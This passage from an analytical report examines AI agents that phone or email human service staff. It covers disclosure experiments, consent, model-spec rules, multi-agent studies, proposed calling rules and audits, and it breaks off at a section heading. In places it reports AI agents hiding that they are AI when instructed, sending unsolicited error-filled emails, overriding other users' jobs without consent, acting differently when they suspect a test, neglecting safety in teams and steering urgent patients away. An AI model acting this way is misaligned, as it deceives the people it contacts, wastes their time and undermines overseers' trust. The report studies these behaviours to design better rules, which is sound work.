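A company could try to detect AI callers automatically. *FEND* (2026) describes software that does this in the other direction, telling an AI caller whether a person or another AI has picked up. The paper warns that an operator can easily evade such detection by changing the pace of its agent's speech. Software that mistakes a human for a machine may also hang up on them. On a support line, the callers most likely to be wrongly cut off would include people with unusual speech and people who type their words for a computer to read aloud. *FEND*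 treats detection as an addition to disclosure, and cautions that relying on detection could make it seem normal for AI callers not to identify themselves.

### What people do when they know

Developers and users often have a reason not to say that a caller is AI, because people respond less well when they are told. The best-known evidence is *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo and colleagues, 2019), an experiment that randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from a chatbot or a human worker. When the chatbot did not disclose that it was a machine, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%, which implies that it sold less than the inexperienced workers did.

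Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt, and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic even though its abilities were the same. Luo and colleagues attribute this to a subjective perception of machines. That may be true, but customers don't need a good reason to refuse a sales call. The drop in sales after disclosure also indicates how many customers of the undisclosed chatbot would not have bought if they had known. Disclosing later in the call reduced the effect, which suits the seller, but by then the customer has already given time she might have wanted to keep.

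A second experiment, *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, found a much smaller effect. A truck-sharing platform had a voice chatbot phone 11,000 drivers about jobs. Drivers were about 11% less likely to respond when the chatbot disclosed at the start that it was a machine. Adding filler words and interjections, as Google did with Duplex, increased the likelihood of a response by more than 5.6% and lengthened conversations by more than 24.9%. The fillers also helped when the chatbot had disclosed that it was a machine. The platform wanted longer conversations because they led to more accepted jobs, but at a support desk with a queue, longer calls make other callers wait.

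The drivers wanted work, which probably explains part of the difference between the two experiments. Job applicants also seem to put up with AI callers. A recruitment firm in the Philippines had an AI voice agent interview applicants for customer service jobs. The agent immediately told them it was an AI and that a human recruiter would make the decision. According to Chicago Booth's *AI on the Job*, only 3.2% of candidates ended the interview because they disliked talking to an AI, while 8% of the interviews ended because the system failed. When the firm offered applicants a choice, 78% chose the AI.

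People are quicker to hang up when they have less to gain from the call. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues, 2025), an AI interviewer called 104 members of a US survey panel that pays for completed surveys. The interviewer said it was an AI and gave them the chance to stop. Of the 70 people who picked up, 29 (41%) hung up during the introduction. In an earlier round, before the researchers fixed the AI's stutters and long silences, 58% hung up at that point. The study had no human interviewers for comparison, so it cannot show how many people hung up because of the AI rather than the survey.

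| Calls | Disclosure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sales calls to more than 6,200 customers | Before the conversation, compared with none | More than 79.7% fewer purchases, and shorter calls |
| Calls to 11,000 truck drivers about jobs | At the start, compared with none | Response about 11% less likely |
| Interviews for customer service jobs | At the start, for everyone | 3.2% left because they disliked the AI |
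| Survey calls to 104 panel members | In the introduction, for everyone | 29 of 70 hung up during the introduction |

People might be more willing to deal with an AI caller if they are told why an AI is calling. Grabe and Lübke (2025) registered a trial, *Justification for AI Use*, in which an AI agent would phone 8,000 customers of a technology company to arrange appointments. Half would hear an extra sentence explaining why an AI was calling, for example that it could offer an earlier date. The researchers planned to compare bookings and, if the company had the data, calls that ended unsuccessfully within a minute. The registration includes no results.

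Disclosure explains only part of an AI caller's disadvantage. Choi, Huang and colleagues found in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* that AI callers were substantially worse than humans at getting borrowers to repay overdue loans. A year later, borrowers first called by the AI had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment than those called only by humans.

Users can nevertheless benefit when an agent conceals that it is an AI. Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, describes experiments in which people were less fair and cooperative when they knew that an AI was deciding for another person, but behaved normally when they were unsure. Support staff may do the same. An employee with discretion over a $60 refund might grant it to a customer who sounds upset and refuse it to a machine reading out the same facts. Even a user with an honest claim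 then has a reason to prefer an agent that doesn't disclose that it is an AI.

In all these telephone studies, the people who answered were customers, drivers, applicants or survey panel members, who could leave whenever they liked. Support workers often have to stay on the line, so if they dislike talking to an AI agent, they might show it by being brief. This could even be an advantage if they still solve the problem, because a shorter call frees the line sooner.

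### Does taking the job mean accepting any caller?

The simplest argument that staff have already consented is that they accepted a contract to answer whoever calls. Their employer decides whom to serve, and an AI agent calls on behalf of one of the employer's customers, so dealing with the agent is part of the job. Staff do not individually approve calls from an interpreter, a lawyer's secretary or a husband asking about his wife's bill, and are not expected to.

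The comparison with human go-betweens is a good one, because they also speak for someone else and often know less about the case than the customer does. The argument is probably sufficient for a brief call to a business that wants customers, if the agent says it is an AI. The objections matter more when the calls are long or numerous, or when the person who answers is not an employee.

One objection is that when workers signed their contracts, they reasonably took "whoever calls" to mean people. But jobs change, and employers introduced email and live chat without asking every worker to agree. Staff turnover also weakens the objection. By some estimates, up to 60% of US call-centre workers leave each year, so before long most will have started the job after AI agents began to call.

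But a company that introduces live chat can train its staff, change their targets and negotiate with their union. When the change comes from outside, as when customers start using AI agents, the company may do none of this. If it judges employees by the average length of their calls, a worker who gets several slow AI callers will look less productive through no fault of her own. This is a reason for the employer to decide openly whether to accept AI callers and to adjust its targets, but not a reason to give each employee a veto.

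Another objection is that the employer's consent is not the worker's. An employer can decide how staff spend their paid hours, including whether they serve customers' software. But a worker has not agreed to let a caller's AI company keep a recording of her voice, and her employer cannot agree to that, or to her being lied to, on her behalf. If she could lose her job for hanging up, staying on the line does not show that she agrees. The objection does not apply to a mechanic who owns his garage and answers his own phone, because he can tell the agent not to call again.

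The argument from the contract fails for volunteers, who have no wage to make up for an evening they did not want to spend talking to software. Someone who gives two evenings a week to a helpline for lonely older people does so to help those people. An agent serves that purpose if it helps an isolated man connect to the helpline and then leaves the conversation to him, but not if it chats with the volunteer so that its developer can see how well it handles emotion, even if it discloses what it is. The charity could agree to such test calls, but it would be using volunteers' time for something other than what they offered it for, so it should at least ask them first.

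None of these forms of consent covers deception. A bartender who is happy to tell anyone the price has not agreed to be deceived about who is asking. The employee's consent therefore depends on the model disclosing that it is a machine, which many of the tested models failed to do.

### The call, the recording and the test

Someone who agrees to take a call has not agreed to be recorded or to serve as a test subject. In the Irish calls, Cortland's system kept a transcript of each conversation, and another AI model extracted the prices. Jokes that bartenders made to a supposed customer then appeared in the international press with the names of their pubs. Publishing the price of a pint does little harm, since any customer can read it on the wall. But a worker might mind being quoted where her boss could read it, especially if she had sworn at the caller.

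Leybzon and colleagues came closer to asking for each agreement separately. The people they called had joined a survey panel, chosen to be surveyed by phone and not opted out of automated surveys. They learned that the interviewer was an AI only at the start of the call, but they could then leave. Even this process relied on people who had agreed to take part in research before the first call, which support desk staff have not done.

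Testing needs separate consent because it changes who benefits from the employee's work. When an agent disputes a real bill, the employee who answers is helping a customer, but when a developer has its agent call the same desk to test whether the agent can navigate the menu, the employee is doing unpaid work that helps only the developer. Academic researchers have faced this problem for decades, and two of their disputes are useful precedents.

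#### The privacy-law emails

In December 2021, researchers at Princeton and at Radboud University in the Netherlands emailed website operators as part of a study, asking how they complied with European and Californian privacy law. The researchers disclosed the study in some emails, including one sent from Princeton on 14 December (Princeton University, 2021). Other emails did not mention Princeton or any research and asked for a response within 45 days, according to MediaPost's *Princeton To Delete Data From Botched 'Secret Shopper' Privacy Study*. The researchers had posed as consumers, and the recipients included nonprofits and bloggers, MediaPost's *Princeton Apologizes For Controversial 'Secret Shopper' Privacy Study* reported.

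Some recipients feared a lawsuit or an investigation. A privacy lawyer quoted in Boing Boing's *Princeton study tricked small websites into thinking they could be sued* (2021) said that even he would have to research the answers to the email's questions. He wrote that many small sites would need to pay outside lawyers by the hour, during a pandemic, without knowing that the email was part of a study.

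The researchers stopped early, promised to delete the data and said they would tell recipients to disregard the emails. Jonathan Mayer, the Princeton professor in charge, apologised. He wrote that he had read every message sent to the team and was "dismayed" that the emails had come across as security risks or legal threats.

Princeton's institutional review board, which checks whether research treats people properly, had decided beforehand that the study did not involve human subjects. US rules define a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains information, and the emails asked about websites. Because it relied on this definition, the board overlooked the people who would have to read the emails, worry about them and perhaps pay for advice.

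A developer's test calls could avoid review in the same way. If an agent phones 500 garages to ask about brake pads, the data are about the garages' prices or the agent's performance, not the mechanics. A company that pays for its own tests usually doesn't need a review board's approval anyway, because the US rules mainly apply to research that the federal government conducts or funds.

#### Mystery shoppers who call doctors

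Some research needs undisclosed calls. In 2012 and 2013, the physician Karin Rhodes and colleagues used trained callers who posed as new patients and made almost 13,000 calls to primary care practices in ten US states. About 85% of callers who said they had private insurance could get an appointment, compared with 58% of those who said they had Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. A practice that turned Medicaid patients away might well have given a more favorable answer to a caller who said she was a researcher.

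Calling under a false identity makes people angry even when the purpose is good. In 2011, the US health department planned to have callers posing as patients contact more than 4,000 doctors. It dropped the plan within days of a public outcry from doctors and politicians, who saw it as government snooping.

Even when a review board treats the people who answer as human subjects, US rules let it waive consent if the study carries no more than minimal risk, does not harm the subjects' rights and welfare, and could not practicably be done without the waiver. Where appropriate, the researchers must inform people afterwards. There is a good case that Rhodes's calls met the third condition, because disclosure would have changed the behaviour being measured.

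Most tests of AI agents would fail that condition. A developer can pay people to play support staff, and when it needs real phone lines, it can ask a few companies for permission. Cortland's price survey would probably fail too, because an agent that announced itself could have asked the same question. Fewer bartenders might have answered, but that risk did not make the survey impossible. Hayes found out afterwards and did not mind, which counts in the project's favour, but informing people later is an additional safeguard and cannot replace the other conditions.

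### Agents that write to strangers

A message can be unwelcome even when it says it comes from an AI. AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage, gives AI agents computers, email accounts and an open-ended goal while the public watches. On Christmas Day 2025, the goal was to do random acts of kindness. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, Willison (2025) used the project's logs to reconstruct what happened. An agent running Claude Opus 4.5 decided to thank famous programmers. It found the email address of Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, in the public record of a code change and sent him several paragraphs of praise. It had already written to two others that morning.

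Pike was furious even though the email identified its sender as an AI. According to a notice at the bottom, the project published all conversations with the system by default. Pike had not agreed to be contacted, and a reply complaining about it could have been published too.

Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, responded that the emails had probably wasted very little time. That is true of a single thank-you note, which a programmer can delete in seconds. But he conceded that the team should have acted sooner, when agents started emailing organisations as part of an earlier goal to reduce poverty. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes about 300 emails that its agents tried to send to charities and game journalists within two weeks. Most contained factual errors, and many never arrived because the agents had invented the addresses. Charity staff who received one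 had to work out which parts were true.

The team told its agents not to send unsolicited emails only after strangers had complained, though an instruction on the first day would have prevented the emails. According to the project's own summary, quoted in It's FOSS's *F*** You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*, the agents then began designing "consent-based frameworks" and a prototype platform that people could opt into.

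Willison argues that a human should always decide whether to take up a stranger's time. In May 2026, he repeated the point about another experiment, in which an agent sent suppliers emails marked "EMERGENCY" to correct its own mistaken orders and submitted a document that police had to send back for revision. He wants the people who run such experiments to review every outgoing action that affects others.

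Human review would have stopped the email to Pike, because nobody at Sage particularly wanted to thank him. Review would be less likely to stop a call to a support desk, because a customer who wants her $60 back has good reason to approve it.

### What call-centre workers and unions have said

Call-centre workers and their unions have so far spoken mostly about the AI that employers introduce. For example, the union-backed California law that gives customers a way to reach a human concerns companies' chatbots. A union that wants companies to employ more people could welcome calls from AI agents, because someone has to answer them, or it could oppose the calls as a new form of overwork.

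For *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (2025), Qin, Liu and colleagues spent a week at a power company's call centre in China and interviewed 13 staff about an assistant that transcribes calls and fills in forms. The workers liked being able to scroll back for an address, and one used the transcript to continue a call when his headset failed. But the assistant split up phone numbers, handled strong accents poorly and wrongly labelled loud voices as angry. One worker said trimming its text could take longer than writing a short note herself.

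These workers were describing a tool on their own screens at a single site, so their views do not show what staff think of AI callers, though they suggest what such callers might change. The staff found it hard to follow customers who spoke or recited long ID numbers quickly. A well-designed agent could read out an account number slowly and repeat it on request, and unlike an angry customer, it would have no reason to shout. But an agent that misheard an address would create the same kind of correction work as the assistant did, and the employee could not fix the mistake by editing a form.

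Staff may therefore prefer some AI callers to the people those callers represent. An employer could find out by letting its workers choose, as the recruitment firm in the Philippines did with its applicants. The employer could route agents that identify themselves as AI to a separate queue, let employees volunteer for it, and see how many stayed after a month.

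## What rules could agents be trained to follow?

Employers can choose how their staff deal with AI callers, but developers shape an agent's behaviour before it makes a call. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which rule out unauthorised whistleblowing, also contain rules about people other than the user. A developer that wanted to protect the staff who answer calls could build on these rules.

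### What the published rules cover

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following social and professional norms. Those circumstances arguably include a customer waiting at a receptionist's desk. Honesty means being truthful about what the model knows and does, which would seem to forbid a voice agent from claiming to be human but doesn't settle whether it has to volunteer that it is an AI.

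The previous version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), was specific about side effects. It said models should prefer approaches that are "minimally disruptive" to users and non-users alike. Its examples include sending an email, and even producing text, because that uses the user's time and money, but none mentions the time the recipient spends reading the email.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions similar in practice, but noted that OpenAI had changed the side-effects principle from a root rule, which nobody can override, to one that a user can explicitly override. According to an AI model that Mowshowitz consulted, this made no practical difference. It might for a support desk, because the user who can now tell the agent to ignore the disruption is the one who gains from the call.

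Both versions of OpenAI's Model Spec limit when a model may act without asking. Under the 2025 version, an agent works within an agreed scope that sets out which tools it may use, how much it may spend, when it must stop and when it needs approval. It may advise a user who has fallen out with a colleague, but must never message the colleague on its own initiative. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives an example from the new version, in which an agent that automatically pays bills asks first if the payee's bank details have changed. So an agent may phone a company to dispute a $60 charge if its user tells it to, but not if the user only grumbles about the bill. A developer could also use the scope to limit how much of other people's time the agent may take, such as 20 minutes with an employee.

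Askell and colleagues, in Anthropic's constitution, distinguish the parties whose instructions Claude follows (Anthropic, the business that deploys it and the user) from everyone else. Claude doesn't have to obey an employee who answers the phone, but it should treat her decently and must not deceive or harm her for its user's benefit. It must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. It should also pause for confirmation before destructive steps, though an ordinary phone call doesn't really count as one.

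Google had no equivalent document in summer 2026, and the quotas and opt-outs in its calling product come closest. For Grok, the closest equivalent is the Grok Bot terms, which bind the subscriber and not the model.

The passages on side effects and third parties in the OpenAI and Anthropic documents could support a rule against wasting an employee's time, but they don't describe that time as a shared resource that can run out. Publishing a rule also doesn't ensure that models follow it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, and in the disclosure tests described earlier, a short instruction was enough to make Claude usually hide that it was an AI.

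### Why good service to each user may not be enough

An agent can be polite, honest and brief and still lengthen the wait for everyone behind it (the queue externality described earlier). It usually can't see those people, and its user has asked it to help only her. Askell and colleagues suggest a useful exercise in which Claude imagines everyone who might plausibly send the same message and picks the response that works best as a policy for all of them. They use it mainly for requests that a few people might misuse, but with phone calls, the total number can be a problem even when every sender is honest.

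*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested what happens when each user has a separate agent and all the agents need the same limited resource. In one arrangement, a single coordinating agent served every user. In another, each user had an agent and the agents could message each other. In a third, the "silent team", the agents could not message each other. The study used 77 scenarios in four simulated settings, and normally ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement.

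In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. In another, four programmers needed the same testing machines before a release deadline. The setting closest to a staffed service was a fully booked clinic. When urgent patients contacted it, an agent could fit one in only by moving a routine appointment, and then had to rebook the displaced patient.

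| Setting | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent per user, with messaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Release deadline | Value of merged work, as a share of the best possible | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% / 74.2% | 70.5% / 65.3% |

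Each cell gives the figure for Claude Opus 5 first, then the one for Claude Sonnet 5. In the fourth setting, where assistants arranged group meals and trips, the coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

With the computing budget, many agents never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a developer that judged agents only by total output might reward it.

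Agents from different companies that phone the same hotline can't communicate with each other, so they most resemble the silent teams. In the computing budget scenario, silent teams reached only 7% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. But in the clinic scenario, where all the agents could see the same calendar and patient notes, silent teams did as well as or better than talking teams for four of the five models. Publishing a hotline's current wait and the status of each case might therefore achieve more than building a system for agents to negotiate with each other.

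The comparison is limited because the simulated agents competed for computing time or appointments, and no employee had to answer them. The coordinator also knew every user's request, but no company knows what everyone calling a hotline wants. A large developer could still coordinate its own users' calls.

#### When nobody owns the problem

Even agents with a common goal can neglect a problem the whole group shares. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single Claude agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

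It was impossible to meet both targets. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if the other 73 were discharged at $500 each, the average cost would be $1,445, above the target. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost, and teams favoured low cost more than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 but only about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, so a more capable model does not reliably make a safer team.

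Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap between single agents and teams in the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the whole system less often, noticed harm less often and were less likely to fix the harm they noticed. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The link was weaker in the news task.

The most reliable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work, and have the manager write down the safety requirements. Group chats, peer review and telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help. All the agents were Claude models working for one organisation, so the result doesn't carry over directly to assistants working for thousands of unrelated people. But it gives reason to doubt that a general instruction to "be considerate of busy services"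 would do much. A developer would do better to make someone responsible for the total number of calls, with the power to reduce it.

### Eight candidate rules

The rules below are proposals. Google already follows some of them in part, but nobody has tested them together.

| Rule | Reason | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Try self-service first | A form or published answer takes little or no staff time | Delay when the website is poor |
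| Call only for a real need of the user | An idle question takes as many staff minutes as an important one | The agent may misjudge the need |
| Disclose at once | The employee can decide how to respond before she has spent time | More refusals, and perhaps less generous treatment |
| Use one line at a time | One user can't occupy several places in a queue | Slower results |
| Stop when asked | The people who answer get some control | Firms can use it to avoid complaints |
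| Share answers instead of repeating calls | One call can serve many users | Answers go out of date |
| Never use a live line for practice | Practice calls take staff time and help only the developer | Developers must pay for realistic tests |
| Hand over to the user when a person is needed | Staff can check identity and hear the user's own account | The user has to be available |

Some of these rules need clearer definitions before a developer could train or test for them. For example, a user could be said to have a real need if they would do something different depending on the answer. Someone choosing a garage for Thursday meets that test, but someone who is only curious about what garages charge does not. The test also works for calls that don't ask a question, such as cancellations, because the user wants something to change.

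A rule to "stop when asked" has to specify which agents it covers. If a mechanic tells one user's agent not to call again, and another user's copy of the same agent calls an hour later, the mechanic will feel ignored. The developer should apply the mechanic's request to all its agents. Mowshowitz reports that the new Model Spec forbids a model to get around a restriction by delegating the job or acting indirectly. Under that rule, an agent could not respond to a refusal by passing the number to another calling service.

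The ban on practice mostly concerns developers, since they set up the tests. But a model may mistake a real call for a test and handle it carelessly. OpenAI tells its models to treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation. The same default would protect a support worker whose oddly scripted greeting makes the call seem like a test.

An agent that hands a call over to its user can still help with the rest of the errand. It can prepare a summary, wait on hold and bring the user in for the few minutes when she is needed. If the user cannot speak on the phone, the agent should keep speaking for her and offer the employee another way to check her identity.

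Emergency and crisis lines need the stricter defaults set out earlier.

### The rules applied to three tasks

#### Pricing a haircut at 30 salons

Suppose a user asks her agent to find the cheapest haircut among 30 salons in her city. The obvious approach is to phone all of them, which at two minutes a call would take an hour of stylists' time, probably while they are with customers.

Suppose instead that the agent reads the salons' websites and finds 18 prices. If prices are spread evenly between $30 and $60, the expected lowest of *n* prices is

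30 + 30 ÷ (*n* + 1) dollars.

With 18 prices, the user can expect to pay about $31.58. Phoning the other 12 salons would lower this to $30.97, saving the user 61 cents but taking 24 minutes of other people's work. The agent should report the 18 prices it has and make no more calls.

If no salon publishes its prices, some calls are justified. The *n*th call saves the user an average of 30 ÷ (*n* × (*n* + 1)) dollars, or $1.50 for the fourth call and 54 cents for the seventh. Each two-minute call costs a salon 60 cents in staff time, at the starting wage of 30 cents a minute used earlier for tax office phone staff, so the agent should stop after six. Even this limit is generous to the user, since part of what she saves is income that a salon loses.

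Developers can reduce the number of calls by sharing answers between users. If 100 people in the city want the same information from all 30 salons in a week, calling separately for each person would take 3,000 calls. A developer that stores the answers needs at most 30, so it may be reasonable to phone every salon once. The salons would also benefit, because customers who might not have heard of them would see their prices. The developer should record the date of each price and let salons correct it.

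#### Chasing a late benefit payment

A man's housing benefit is three days late and his rent is due on Friday. He clearly has a real need, and the agent can't learn about his case from another user's call, so the rules should lead it to phone quickly.

The agent first checks his online account, which takes a minute and might show that the office needs a document. If the account shows nothing useful, it phones, at a quiet hour if one comes soon enough. Before calling, it should collect his reference number, the date of the last payment and the rent deadline so that it can give them all in one call. Paliskara and colleagues' clinic results suggest that this helps. With GPT-5.6-sol, teams handled 92.8% of cases successfully when each patient gave all the urgent facts in one call, but 56.9% when the facts arrived in pieces over two to five calls.

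When an official answers, the agent should say that it is an AI and bring the man onto the line for the identity check. It should ask why the payment is late, when it will arrive and whether an emergency payment is available. If the official promises the money by Thursday, the agent should wait until the end of that day and, if nothing has arrived, call again as soon as the office next opens. Giving up after one call out of consideration for the staff would leave the man unable to pay his rent.

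#### Checking a hotline's opening hours for a report

A researcher writing about support for older people wants to include a helpline's opening hours. She doesn't need help from the line, and the hours are almost certainly on its website. The agent should copy them from there and note the date.

If two pages give different hours for a charity's helpline, the agent can email the charity's office, where someone can reply when they have time. It should not ring the helpline. Even a 30-second call may keep a volunteer from answering someone who has spent an hour working up the courage to phone. Under this rule, the agent may have to describe the hours as unconfirmed in its report, which its readers can accept.

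### Objections to the rules

#### Agents could become too cautious

A model that learns to avoid bothering people may fail users who have no other way to get help. This happened in Paliskara and colleagues' clinic, where many of the patients who missed their deadline did so because the agent had steered them elsewhere. When all the facts came in one call, Sonnet 5's agents offered 53% of these patients alternatives such as a waiting list, self-care advice or the emergency department. When the facts were scattered, the figure was 78%. Opus 5's agents tended to book a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

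More explicit instructions fixed most of this. The researchers told every agent not to redirect an urgent patient to an alternative, to act on relevant information whoever supplied it, and to book before ending the call. Joint success rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, higher than the coordinators achieved without these instructions. Rules for phone agents should therefore state when to call as firmly as when not to. If self-service fails once, or the user can't use it because of a disability, the agent should phone.

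Agents may also stay cautious after the shortage that justified their caution has ended. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports this kind of underuse. If a hotline doubles its staff and agents continue to stay away, the new employees will sit idle while users go without help. Agents therefore need current information about the service rather than a fixed belief that it is busy.

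#### Firms with bad service could benefit

Companies could use rules meant to protect staff to increase their own profits. A company that hides its phone number behind a useless help page would benefit if agents always tried that page first. It might also tell every agent to stop calling to avoid paying refunds.

Limits on the rules can prevent much of this. An agent should give self-service one proper attempt, then phone if the form fails or the company misses its own deadline. Sharing what agents find could also help. Once one agent finds that a refund form is broken, the developer can let the others skip it, so the company no longer benefits from making each customer waste time on it.

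An agent that is asked to stop calling should stop, but the customer should still be able to pursue her claim. The agent should tell her what happened, then help her write a complaint or phone the company herself. If a company bans agents from its phone lines and offers no working alternative, a developer could reasonably let its agent call anyway for customers with an open dispute, where the law allows. The agent should still end a call when the employee asks, because she didn't design the refund process.

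#### Somebody has to decide which services are scarce

An agent on hold can estimate how busy a line is, but it lacks information about whether the other callers want refunds or urgently need food. The developer has little more information, and it earns money when its users get what they want. The service has better information about its queue, but a firm that wants to avoid paying refunds has a reason to exaggerate how overstretched it is.

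OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one that its models should pursue on their own. If models followed instructions only when these fitted the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be deciding moral questions for everyone. A list of services considered too valuable for agents to call would raise the same problem on a smaller scale.

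The service could set the terms itself, as long as it took on obligations when it claimed that its staff's time was scarce. A public office or company that wanted agents to stay off its phone line would have to offer a written channel, publish its reply time and keep to it, and agents would follow its terms while it did so. Paliskara and colleagues found some support for this kind of arrangement in the release-deadline setting. Once the Opus 5 agents knew the release manager's order of priority, they did about as well without a team lead as with one, and they did not have to agree among themselves about what mattered.

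Small services may never publish terms for calls from agents, so developers should assume that staff time is scarce at crisis lines and at public offices that people rely on for food or rent. A regulator or an association of charities could maintain a list of these services, so that a developer isn't the only judge of calls it profits from.

### A fixed rule, trained judgement or a cap in the product

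A developer can put these rules into effect by training the model to follow a fixed rule, training it to exercise judgement, or building a limit into the software around it. OpenAI leans more towards fixed rules and Anthropic towards judgement. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's constitution as more concerned with character and virtue.

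Fixed rules are predictable and easy to check. "Say that you are an AI in your first sentence" leaves little to interpret, and an employee can tell immediately if the agent breaks it. But Askell and colleagues worry that a model made to follow a rule in unusual cases where it works against a person's interest might learn to care more about protecting itself than about helping. An example would be an agent that follows a rule by telling a blind user for the third time to try the web form.

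Trained judgement can handle cases that no rule anticipates. Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, describe how Anthropic tries to instil values by explaining the reasons for them. Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, quotes a passage that puts less weight on ethical theory than on knowing how to act well in a specific situation. An agent needs that skill to decide whether a late payment is urgent enough for a second call. However, judgement is hard to verify from outside, and even a wise agent can't take account of 5,000 other calls it doesn't know about.

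A cap built into the product can limit how many calls an organization gets from all users' agents combined, as Google's quota per business does. The cap also holds when a user begs the agent to try again. But unless the developer builds in exceptions, someone who has no money for rent faces the same limit as someone shopping for a haircut.

Paliskara and colleagues' group-order setting gives some evidence for software limits. Agents often completed an order before reading another user's message about it. Written house rules against this improved the Claude teams' results, but they still performed well below the coordinator. The researchers then reran orders that had failed. With Opus 5, 45.5% succeeded when nothing was changed, and 73.1% succeeded when the software blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 30.3% and 62.3%. At the clinic, by contrast,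 written instructions were enough, probably because the missing step was a decision the agents could make once they knew what was expected.

The best way to enforce a rule depends on the rule. Software can count lines, enforce opt-outs, block test calls to real numbers and play a fixed disclosure, so these tasks shouldn't be left to the model. Judging whether a need is real, when self-service has failed and when to bring in the user requires a trained model with clear instructions. Somebody at the developer also has to monitor the total number of calls and be able to spread a sudden surge over the week, with the most urgent cases going first.

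## How could outsiders check how agents use human services?

A developer can publish good rules and still run agents that break them. The people who answer the phone can't easily find out, because each of them hears only their own calls. If an agent calls a support desk three times in a morning, the employee can't tell whether it made a one-off mistake or does this to every company. An outside audit could tell the difference. It would examine the agents, whereas the exposure audits proposed for government services would examine the offices that agents contact.

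### What to measure

Five proposed measures would cover most of the rules for phone agents. Researchers have tested how often models disclose that they are AI when asked, but there seems to be no published audit of the burden phone agents place on the staff who answer.

| Proposed measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Staff minutes per task | All the time staff spend, including on failed and repeated calls, divided by the number of tasks completed |
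| Avoidable calls | Share of calls where the website had the answer or a working form |
| Repeat and parallel calls | Calls about the same case before anything could have changed, and simultaneous calls to one organisation for the same user |
| Time to disclosure | Seconds from the employee's first words to a clear statement that the caller is an AI |
| Obedience to a request to stop | Share of requests after which none of the developer's agents calls that number again |

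Staff minutes per task can differ greatly from the length of a call. Suppose an agent takes on 100 billing disputes, makes 150 calls of five minutes each and settles 75 of the disputes. Staff spend 750 minutes on the calls, or ten minutes per settled dispute. If customers who phone for themselves need only eight, the agent uses more staff time than they do.

Averages can also leave out the worst cases. If an agent discloses after two seconds in 95 calls and never discloses in the other five, its average disclosure time is two seconds because those five calls aren't counted. The auditor should report them separately.

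An agent that never phones anyone would score perfectly on nearly every measure in the table, so the audit also has to record how many users got what they needed and how often the agent failed to call when it should have. In the simulated clinic described earlier, agents often failed urgent patients by steering them elsewhere.

### Simulated desks

An auditor could build an imitation support desk with a recorded menu, a hold queue, a website and customer accounts, and have an AI model or a paid actor play the employee. Existing benchmarks for voice agents supply some of the parts. In MTVA-Bench, for example, simulated people talk to a model that can use tools. An audit would instead have the simulated person play the employee, and would record how much of the desk's time the agent uses and whether it completes the task.

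The main advantage is that the auditor controls the conditions. She can put a working refund form on the website in only half the runs and see whether the agent phones less often in those runs. She can give a thousand copies of the agent the same complaint on the same morning and count how many dial at once. She can also have the employee ask the agent to stop in many ways, from "take us off your list" to "please don't ring here again". Varying the wording matters because a model's response can depend heavily on it, as RealityTest showed for disclosure.

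The test desk must not be connected to real phone lines or email, because misconfigurations have let agents under test reach real outside systems, as Anthropic described in a September 2026 assessment.

Simulated employees don't have queues of impatient customers or faulty headsets, so the staff minutes they record are better for comparing agents than for estimating how much staff time agents would take up at a real desk. Agents may also behave differently if they recognise a test. When Anthropic re-created one of its incidents as a simulation, two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. The company is therefore cautious about how far the results apply to the real world. A phone agent could instead be more considerate when it suspects that someone is checking.

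#### What 300 clean calls can prove

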